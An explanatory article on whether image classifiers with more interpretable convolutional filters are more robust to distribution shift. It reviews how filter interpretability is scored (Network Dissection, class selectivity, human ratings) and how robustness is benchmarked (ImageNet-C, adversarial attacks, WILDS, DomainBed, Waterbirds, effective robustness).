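# Do more interpretable filters make image classifiers robust to unseen conditions?

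## What is an interpretable filter, and what is claimed for it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ski resort". A training procedure uses many labelled pictures to adjust the program's internal numbers until most of its labels are right. The best-studied kind of classifier is the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small templates called filters slide across the picture and respond wherever they match. Some filters are interpretable, meaning that they match a pattern a person can name, such as a vertical edge, a patch of snow or a wheel. Many others match nothing recognisable, or several unrelated things at once.

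Classifiers often fail when the lighting, weather, camera or background differs from the training images. Researchers have long suspected that networks with interpretable filters would fail less often. Testing this requires a score for how interpretable a filter is, and existing scores do not always agree.

### From edges to objects

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the grid over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it, and adds up the products, then moves the grid along and repeats. For example, a filter might have three rows of −1, 0, 1, and every row of the picture might have the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, dark on the left and bright on the right. Over the first three columns, each row gives (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0, so the total is 0. One step to the right, the pixel values in each row are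 1, 1, 8, which give 7, so the total is 21. The next step covers 1, 8, 8 and also gives 21. This filter therefore responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right and gives zero on areas of uniform brightness. An edge with its bright side on the left would give −21, which most networks replace with zero.

The grid of totals is the filter's feature map, and a filter and its feature map make up one unit of the layer. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that many later studies analyze, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in its first layer and 256 filters in its fifth. Three layers without sliding filters follow, and the last has one output for each of 1,000 classes.

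From the second layer on, filters work on the previous layer's feature maps. A filter that adds the response of a vertical-edge unit to that of a horizontal-edge unit just below it responds to a corner. Later layers can combine corners and textures into parts, and parts into objects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, collected people's descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People could describe 57 units in the first layer, of which 36 matched colours and 2 matched objects. They could describe 194 units in the fifth layer, of which 114 matched objects.

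Many units can't be described by a single concept. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and call units that respond to one kind of thing monosemantic. For example, Olah and colleagues searched by computer for pictures that would activate one unit as strongly as possible, and over three runs they got shapes resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Freiesleben (2023) reproduces the pictures in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*.

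Part of the reason may be a shortage of room. A layer usually has far fewer filters than the network has concepts to encode, as Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out: AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units to serve 1,000 classes and all their parts. On the superposition hypothesis, the network copes by storing more features than it has units, so that each unit carries a blend of several. (A feature, in this sense, is a unit or a direction across several units that later layers can read.)

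Mixed units can also arise when a network has units to spare. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar responses to two altered copies of the same picture. The training score depends only on the products between pairs of response vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those products unchanged. Suppose two units respond (1, 0) to a dog and (0, 1) to an aeroplane. A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now gives 0.71 for both dogs and aeroplanes, but the product of the two vectors is still 0, so the training score does not favour the original units over the mixed ones. Wang and colleagues propose forbidding negative responses, which rules out this rotation. How and why polysemantic units form in networks generally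 is still an open question.

### The claim and its three versions

A distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a model was trained on and those it is used on. In a well-known example, a network distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If most of the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow, the network labels a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Snow is then a spurious cue, which predicts the class in training but not elsewhere. Weather can also cause problems without a spurious cue. Fog might flatten the pixel row 1, 1, 1, 8, 8 to 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, which reduces the edge filter's response from 21 to 6.

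Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI*. In their discussion, they write that making networks more like the human visual system, including with filters that represent "easily-describable patterns", improves robustness. For this they cite one experiment, in which Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) put a simulated primary visual cortex (an early stage of visual processing in the brain) at the front of a convolutional network. Describable filters were only one part of that simulation, so a gain in robustness could come from their being describable or from something else in the simulated cortex.

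*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim. It reports that monosemantic features outperform polysemantic ones when images are noisy, when many training labels are wrong and when there are few training images, and it presents this as support for a long-standing hypothesis that links interpretability to robustness. It also gives human decisions as an example of something both interpretable and robust, but this is suggestive at best, since people differ from image classifiers in many other ways.

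Writers on the subject often conflate claims that need different evidence. One is that interpretable filters cause robustness. A test of this claim would compare how much accuracy two networks lose in fog when they differ only in how easily people can describe their filters. Räuker and colleagues state that more interpretable networks are more robust to adversaries, meaning attackers who compute a small change to a picture that makes a particular network err. But many of the works they list in support penalise the network's input gradients, which measure how strongly the output changes when single pixels change. A network could have small input gradients and still have filters that nobody can describe. Small computed changes are also a different hazard from fog or a new background.

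Another claim is that training for robustness makes a network more interpretable. Räuker and colleagues list several results that support it. After adversarial training, which uses images that an attacker has altered, researchers found improvements in several properties related to interpretability, including the images they could synthesise to activate single units. Even if the claim is true, it gives no reason to think that making filters describable in some other way would make a network more robust. It also means that we could learn little from finding the two properties together in existing networks, because either could have produced the other.

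The remaining claim is that interpretable filters let a person see what is wrong with a network and repair it, even if the filters don't make it robust by themselves. Someone who finds the unit that responds to snow in the wolf classifier can switch it off, or collect pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Räuker and colleagues list "fixing bugs" among the motives for interpretability research, although they also judge that the field has so far produced few tools that are useful in the real world. Evidence for this claim has to include a person changing the network or its data, and a comparison of accuracy before and after.

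### Scoring a filter against labelled pictures

All three claims require some measure of interpretability. The most influential measure comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which scores each unit on how well it outlines a single visual concept.

The method uses Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including eleven colours, textures, materials, parts, whole objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exact pixels. The method runs every picture through the network and records the unit's feature map. It then sets a threshold for that unit that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, over all positions in all pictures. Since a feature map is coarser than the picture, the method enlarges the map to the size of the labels by interpolation. The pixels above the threshold form a mask, which shows where the unit is strongly active.

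For each concept the method then compares the mask with the labelled region, over the whole collection:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the region) ÷ (pixels in either)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, labelled lamps cover 10,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The union is 13,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000 ÷ 13,000, or about 0.15. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

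The cut-off of 0.04 looks very low. If the mask and the labelled region are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to pass. Freiesleben objects that the cut-off is not explained, and that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by noting that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank.

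A low score also does not always mean a poor match, because a mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels by construction. If sky covers 10% of them, a unit whose active pixels all lie in the sky can score at most roughly 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05. A concept that fills more than about an eighth of the pixels can hardly pass at all, however well the unit matches it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for aeroplanes. Yet a simple threshold on the unit's peak response separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%, in a data set the network had never trained on. The network had learned to classify scenes, and "aeroplane" was not among its labels.

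The score also depends on the list of concepts. A unit that matches something people can name will score badly if Broden has no label for it.

### Scoring a filter by class

Other measures drop the outlines and use only the class labels that every classification data set already has. The class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, is the most common. For each picture one averages the unit's feature map into a single number, and then averages those numbers over all the pictures of each class. The index is

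SI = (largest class mean − mean of the other classes) ÷ (largest class mean + mean of the other classes)

A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has SI = (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) both build the index into training to raise or lower selectivity.

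The index measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others, so a unit that detects a nameable feature shared by several classes can score no higher than a vague one. Suppose a unit detects wheels perfectly, and four of the ten classes in a data set have wheels. If the unit averages 6 on each of those four and 0 on the rest, then its top class averages 6, the other nine average 2, and its index is 0.5, the same as the vague dog unit above. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a unit with a little information about every class scores low.

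A high index can also mislead. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to one dog picture in ten and 0 to the rest, while its average for the other classes is 0.05. Its dog mean is 1 and its index is 0.95 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.9, though it misses 90% of dogs. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compares several selectivity measures on the same units, using AlexNet's responses to 721,536 pictures that it had classified correctly. The units that looked most selective had low hit rates, many false alarms, or both. False alarms can far outnumber hits for the aeroplane unit, because aeroplanes make up only 2 of the 1,000 classes in its test data. If the classes are equal in size and the unit's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 85.6% would mean that nearly 99% of the pictures above its threshold show something other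 than an aeroplane.

Semantic consistency, which Wang and colleagues use, counts pictures instead of averaging responses. It is the share of the pictures on which a unit is active that belong to the most common class among them. If a unit is active on 200 pictures and 120 of them show dogs, its consistency is 0.6. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) defines "active" as a response larger than 0.00001 in absolute value, so a barely measurable response counts as much as a strong one. The measure also ignores pictures on which the unit is inactive, and a unit that is active on exactly one picture gets a perfect score of 1.

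### Asking people

People can also judge units directly. To check their method, Bau and colleagues showed raters fifteen pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. The raters judged only units that other people had already found describable. In AlexNet's fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe what those filters match. Some disagreements were as much about wording as error, as when the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

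Judging only the pictures that excite a unit most has a flaw, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, bring out with a toy case. Take six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on the first three. The right label is plainly "pet". This is how four candidate labels come out:

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
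|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only active pictures can use only the first column of scores, and will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. One randomly deletes half of a concept's labels and the other adds labels that do not belong, and a sound measure should fall in both. Five of the 18 measures they tried passed, including IoU. Judging only highly active pictures failed. Semantic consistency has the same form as the first column, with classes in place of free labels, so it also fails to count the pictures a unit misses.

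Different measures of interpretability also rank networks differently. Bau and colleagues counted the concepts each network detected and found ResNet, the deepest network they tested, the most interpretable and AlexNet the least. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people understood single units in psychophysical experiments, and found no benefit from larger models, larger data sets, newer architectures or different training schemes. Some of the conflict may arise because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, the older VGG network scored higher than ResNet.

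### Objections to labelling single units

Even in the networks that score best, most units fail the overlap test. Freiesleben observes that in ResNet only a small fraction of units exceed an IoU of 0.04 for any concept, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts have a matching unit. Other concepts match too many units, with up to 37 for "airplane". The cap on IoU and the gaps in Broden explain some of the failures, and people could describe 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. But they were judging the pictures that activated each unit most, and "animal" passes under that method. The true share of nameable units probably lies between the share that pass the overlap test and the share that people could describe, but nobody has established it.

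A deeper objection is that the single filter may be the wrong thing to label. For each of 682 Broden concepts, Fong and Vedaldi compared AlexNet's best single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer. They learned the weights on one set of pictures and scored the result on another. The combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best filter for 75.7% of concepts in the fifth layer and 91.6% in the first. These percentages slightly overstate the combination's advantage, because it can always match the best filter by giving every other filter a weight of zero. The size of the gain is better evidence, since combinations scored two to four times as high as single filters in networks trained with labels. Combinations outlined parts and materials best with about 8 filters, objects with 16 and colours with 128.

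Many concepts also shared the same filter. Around 15% of AlexNet's first-layer filters were each the best available filter for at least 20 concepts. A shared filter isn't necessarily polysemantic. Filter 66 in the fifth layer responds to sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as a detector for the torsos of farm animals, a single concept that Broden doesn't label. They also found that for many pictures containing a concept, the best single filter never crossed its threshold. Strong examples are easy to find and print, but readers can learn little from them about how the filter behaves on ordinary pictures.

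The objection most relevant to robustness is that a match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing it must damage what the network does with that concept. IoU, selectivity and consistency test only the first condition. Testing the second requires ablation, in which the experimenter holds a unit's output at zero and measures the effect.

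Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks and found that highly selective units were no more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between a feature map's selectivity and the harm from removing it was −0.43, so removing more selective maps tended to do less harm.

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. In a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, they looked for the units whose removal most hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four, out of 512 in the layer, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

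That last pair of numbers may explain much of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's effect on the network's overall performance, which hardly changes when the network gets worse at recognising one kind of scene. Neither study is quite the test that Freiesleben asks for, which would pick units by their label and then remove them. He expects that removing all 37 aeroplane units would hardly affect ResNet's recognition of aeroplanes, but he infers this from the modest effects of earlier ablations and did not test it.

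The ski-resort case shows that a unit can match a nameable concept and also substantially affect the network's decisions. It gives no reason to expect robustness, because the concept is snow, which a ski resort lacks in summer.

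## How is robustness to unseen conditions measured?

A classifier is robust if it keeps most of its accuracy on pictures unlike those in its training set. Researchers test for this in four main ways, and a network can pass one test and fail another. Corruption tests add noise, blur or fog to ordinary pictures. Adversarial tests add small changes computed to cause errors. Tests of natural shift use unaltered pictures from a new source, such as sketches or an unfamiliar camera. The fourth kind of test changes which classes appear in which contexts, for example by showing huskies rather than wolves in snow.

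| Test | Standard data | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | mean corruption error |
| Adversarial perturbation | any test set, altered by FGSM or PGD | accuracy under attack |
| Natural shift | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch, WILDS, DomainBed | accuracy on the new pictures |
| Changed link between class and context | Waterbirds, CelebA | worst-group accuracy |

The reference point in every row is clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures.

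### Corruptions

Most of these tests start from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 simulated corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

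Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares the network with AlexNet:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts corruptions of different difficulty on a similar scale, since fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network, scores 76.7%.

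ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − clean error)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

Suppose that under some corruption AlexNet errs on 80% of pictures on average and ResNet-50 on 61%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 61 ÷ 80, or 76%, a large improvement on AlexNet's 100%. The relative error instead compares how much each network's error rises from its level on clean pictures. ResNet-50's rises by 37.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so ResNet-50's relative error is 37.1 ÷ 36.5, or 102%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real results, where mCE fell steadily from AlexNet to ResNet while the relative score hardly improved, and if anything got worse.

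ImageNet-C's creators also asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur does not help with other kinds. A method can still overfit to the benchmark if its designers repeatedly test it on the same 15 corruptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a supplementary set of ten other corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar.

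The list of corruptions is somewhat arbitrary. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) argues that such benchmarks group corruptions by convenience rather than by how images form, and that corruptions with the same nominal severity may affect models differently. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) instead bases severity on human performance, testing whether people's accuracy under each distortion differs from their accuracy on undistorted pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues designed *LAION-C* (2025), the most direct successor to ImageNet-C, for networks trained on web pictures.

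### Adversarial perturbations

Fog falls on every network alike. An attacker looks for the change that does most damage to one network, so corruption robustness is an average and adversarial robustness is a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the two roughly as follows, where f is the network, x a picture and y its right label:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

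adversarial robustness = minimum over changes δ smaller than b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

In practice the attacker picks a separate δ for each picture.

The gap between average and worst case can be very large. For example, a first-layer filter of 11 × 11 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 363 weights. If every weight is +1 or −1, an attacker who can shift each input value by ε can change the filter's total by 363ε by shifting every value in the harmful direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the total by √363 × ε, or about 19ε.

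Since the harmful change depends on the network, this test has no fixed set of pictures. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the change in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase L. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps to increase L, bringing the picture back within the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran PGD with limits of 0.5 and 2 brightness levels out of 255, changes that people would hardly notice.

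Accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because another attack may succeed where the first failed. For example, PGD can find a harmful change that a single FGSM step misses. Hendrycks and Dietterich also observe that new defences often fail quickly against new attacks.

Researchers also use the vocabulary of attacks for other tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an "attack success rate" for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions, although these images were not designed to fool a network.

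### New photographs, styles and places

Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes and change where the pictures come from. Researchers built ImageNetV2 by repeating the original test set's collection process as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, according to *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025). ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures in 200 of the classes, so accuracy on it is fairly compared only with clean accuracy on those same 200.

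ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, selected from a large number of labelled downloads. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The set is awkward for a study that modifies a ResNet-50, because the images were chosen for being ones the unmodified network gets wrong. A small gain may mean only that the modified network misclassifies different pictures.

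WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that arise in real use. In iWildCam, a classifier must recognise animals in camera-trap photographs from new locations. In FMoW, it must classify satellite pictures from later years and different regions, and in Camelyon17, it must detect tumours in tissue slides from other hospitals. Each task has fixed training and test sets.

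DomainBed instead rotates the division. It gathers data sets that come in several domains, such as PACS, with seven classes of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The experimenter trains on all domains but one and tests on the one left out:

held-out accuracy(d) = correct labels in domain d ÷ pictures in domain d, after training on the other domains

The usual summary is the average over d, which can hide large differences between domains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports PACS results for ordinary training on top of a frozen network. Held-out accuracy was 93.2% on photographs, 66.0% on paintings, 51.8% on cartoons and 37.6% on sketches, averaging 62.2%. The paper's proposed method raised the average by a little over two points. A gain of that size could come from a single domain, so the four separate accuracies matter more than their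 mean.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that no algorithm designed for robustness to unseen conditions has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. The benchmark uses 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models to study a related problem, predicting a model's accuracy on shifted images without labels for them. Most of the prediction methods tested did well on corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

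### Changed links between class and context

Waterbirds is the standard test for spurious cues, and much of the work on editing networks uses it. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. In the 4,795 training pictures, about 95% of the birds have a background that matches their habitat. Similarly, in CelebA's photographs of faces, blond hair is common among women and rare among men.

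Each combination of a class y and a context e is a group, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups (y, e) of [correct labels in the group ÷ pictures in the group]

A classifier that uses only the background would be about 95% accurate on test pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training pictures. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would misclassify every waterbird over land.

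These data sets are limited as tests of unseen conditions because waterbirds on land, for example, are rare in training but not absent. *Spawrious* (2023) points out this limitation in both Waterbirds and CelebA. It also points out that most DomainBed data sets have unseen domains but no deliberate spurious link. The Spawrious benchmark combines unseen domains with deliberate spurious links.

Researchers still use Waterbirds in 2026, usually alongside other datasets. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also uses MetaShift and NICO++, and reports both average and worst-group accuracy. Reporting both can reveal a trade-off like the one in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tests models that take pictures and text together. Training on more kinds of spurious cue raised accuracy on kinds that were not in the training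 set but lowered it on ordinary pictures.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A network that is better at everything will usually be better in fog too. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

ρ = (accuracy under shift) − β(clean accuracy)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with clean accuracy x. The estimate of β comes from a straight line fitted to the clean and shifted accuracies of 78 networks that had no special robustness training. Both accuracies were first rescaled with the logit function, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.

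Their illustration has two networks. Network A has a clean accuracy of 80% and a shifted accuracy of 75%, and network B has 90% and 76%. Suppose ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 68% under this shift, and those with 90% reach 80%. Then

ρ(A) = 75 − 68 = +7 points

ρ(B) = 76 − 80 = −4 points

Although A's design is more robust to the shift, B labels slightly more of the shifted pictures correctly, so someone who needs a classifier today might reasonably pick B.

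Effective robustness can also flatter a bad idea. A change to a network might lower its clean accuracy a great deal and its shifted accuracy somewhat less than the line predicts, which gives a positive ρ and a worse classifier. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness:

τ = (accuracy under shift with the change) − (accuracy under shift without it)

ρ and τ had opposite signs in a video test that scores each network on the worst of several nearly identical frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of +6.7 points on one such data set, but τ averaged −8.5 points for those built on ResNet-50. Restricting a network's filters could easily have the same effect, so a study of interpretable filters should report both ρ and τ.

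The line fits well for most natural shifts. The share of variation in shifted accuracy that it explains (r²) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 after rounding, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations in further settings, including variants of CIFAR-10 and satellite images.

Few networks rose above the line on these data sets. The main exceptions were trained on far more data, but gained only one or two points on ImageNetV2. One network trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing (ρ = −0.23 points). Robustness to artificial changes had little relation to robustness on ImageNetV2. Among networks with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks.

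Results on the artificial and natural tests are sometimes related. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7, so it was also better in absolute terms. In general, though, a gain on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of a gain on new photographs.

### Where shifted accuracy stops following clean accuracy

If spurious cues did serious harm, some networks should gain clean accuracy but lose shifted accuracy by relying on them. The tight upward line between clean and shifted accuracy seems to suggest that this is rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line results from flaws in the tests. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on a spurious cue, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data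 sets they audited show the line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that relies on grass to recognise cows. The network will still do well on new test pictures from another camera and another country if they also show cows on grass.

An average can also hide a shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the shifted test pictures for subsets on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse. In Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs in DomainBed, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all the pictures from the test location. It was −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000, about 16% of those pictures. The selected pictures included half-hidden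 animals and infrared shots, while those left out tended to be easy, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

These subsets varied in size. For chest X-rays, 55,000 of the 71,433 test pictures formed a subset with a correlation of −0.60. For PACS, with sketches as the test domain, a subset could include only about 6% of the pictures before the correlation rose above −0.3.

Because a search for negative correlations will tend to find some, the team chose the pictures with one set of models and computed the correlation with another. The negative correlation remained, though weaker, when the two sets had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just picking hard or mislabelled pictures. It is less clear that spurious cues cause the negative correlation.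 The team asked language models to describe what the selected pictures had in common, and got no consistent answers. The team also acknowledges that one could argue a cue isn't spurious if it helps on average in new places. However, a cue that reduces total errors can still lead to wrong results for patients in a subgroup where it fails.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two rose together on coloured handwritten digits when few training labels were wrong. When many were wrong and colour was a spurious cue, networks with higher clean accuracy did worse under shift. The same reversal appeared with satellite images, but not when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

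If interpretable filters help by making a network rely less on snow and grass, a test set in which snow and grass still predict the class will not show the benefit, so a null result on that test set does not rule it out. Where the line slopes downward, a β estimated from another data set would give meaningless values of ρ.

### Web pictures and the meaning of "unseen"

For a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, heavy blur or a pencil sketch is a fairly new condition. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, including blurred and foggy photographs, sketches and cartoons. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of such pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A model that does well on ImageNet-C after such training may generalise well, or it may only have trained on similar images.

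Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they judged too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others add digital glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The set has 16 broad classes of 273 photographs each, with every distortion applied at five intensities, for about 131,000 pictures in total. In tests of 58 vision models and 19 laboratory participants, the best models matched or beat the best people.

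Models do worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but this is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are newer to them, because Li and colleagues set the strongest intensity so that either people or a standard model could only guess. A comparison of features is more informative. Li and colleagues measured how far each benchmark is from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of pictures. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

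Mosaics of unrelated pictures are unrealistic, since cameras don't produce them. Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between artificial and natural shifts, so there is little reason to assume that a classifier that does well on mosaics would also do well in a new hospital or on a new street. Most natural conditions are already on the web, so a test limited to conditions that are surely absent from it will mostly use unnatural ones.

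The same difficulty affects tests of spurious cues. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on pictures paired with text, the correlations were no longer negative and ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't count this as robustness, because the models weren't trained specifically on either the "clean" or the "shifted" pictures, and both sets may have been new to them. It is also possible that neither set was new, since the models' training data may have included these public data sets.

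*Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* states that its selected models were never trained on the test distributions. Checking this requires searching the training images, which is possible for LAION but not for a private collection. Smaller-scale pretraining may also include the test conditions. Experiments on Waterbirds, for example, often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes photographed against varied backgrounds.

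### What a fair test of interpretable filters needs

If retraining a network makes more of its filters match things people can name and raises its accuracy in fog by three points, the network may just be a better classifier overall. The simplest way to control for this is to compare networks with equal clean accuracy. If that is impossible, effective and relative robustness together serve much the same purpose, provided there are enough ordinary networks to estimate the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy in unseen conditions.

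Both networks should have the same architecture, training data and training settings. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) varied settings such as the learning rate and got networks with nearly identical clean accuracy that differed markedly under shift. They tested shift in an unusual way, by training a simple linear classifier to recognize new classes from the network's frozen features. They also found that, for some published networks, older weights did better on this test than newer weights with higher clean accuracy. If someone downloads an "interpretable" network and an ordinary one from different sources, a difference in robustness may therefore come from the training settings rather than from interpretability.

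A difference between designs can also be due to chance. Training starts from random weights, so each design needs several runs with different random seeds. Yu, Li and colleagues did five runs for each setting on DomainBed's data sets. Small test groups add more noise. The worst group they use for CelebA has 180 pictures, and for a network that gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 180), or 3.7 percentage points. A three-point gain on that group is smaller than the standard error, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

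Most methods for making filters interpretable have a strength setting, which the experimenter must not choose by looking at the test domain. If the experimenter tries ten strengths and reports the one that does best in fog, the score partly reflects luck. The experimenter should instead use the training domains, or separate corruptions such as the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for validation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual procedure may still leak information about the test data. *NICO++* (2023) presents a data set of objects in many contexts, on which such leaks offer less advantage.

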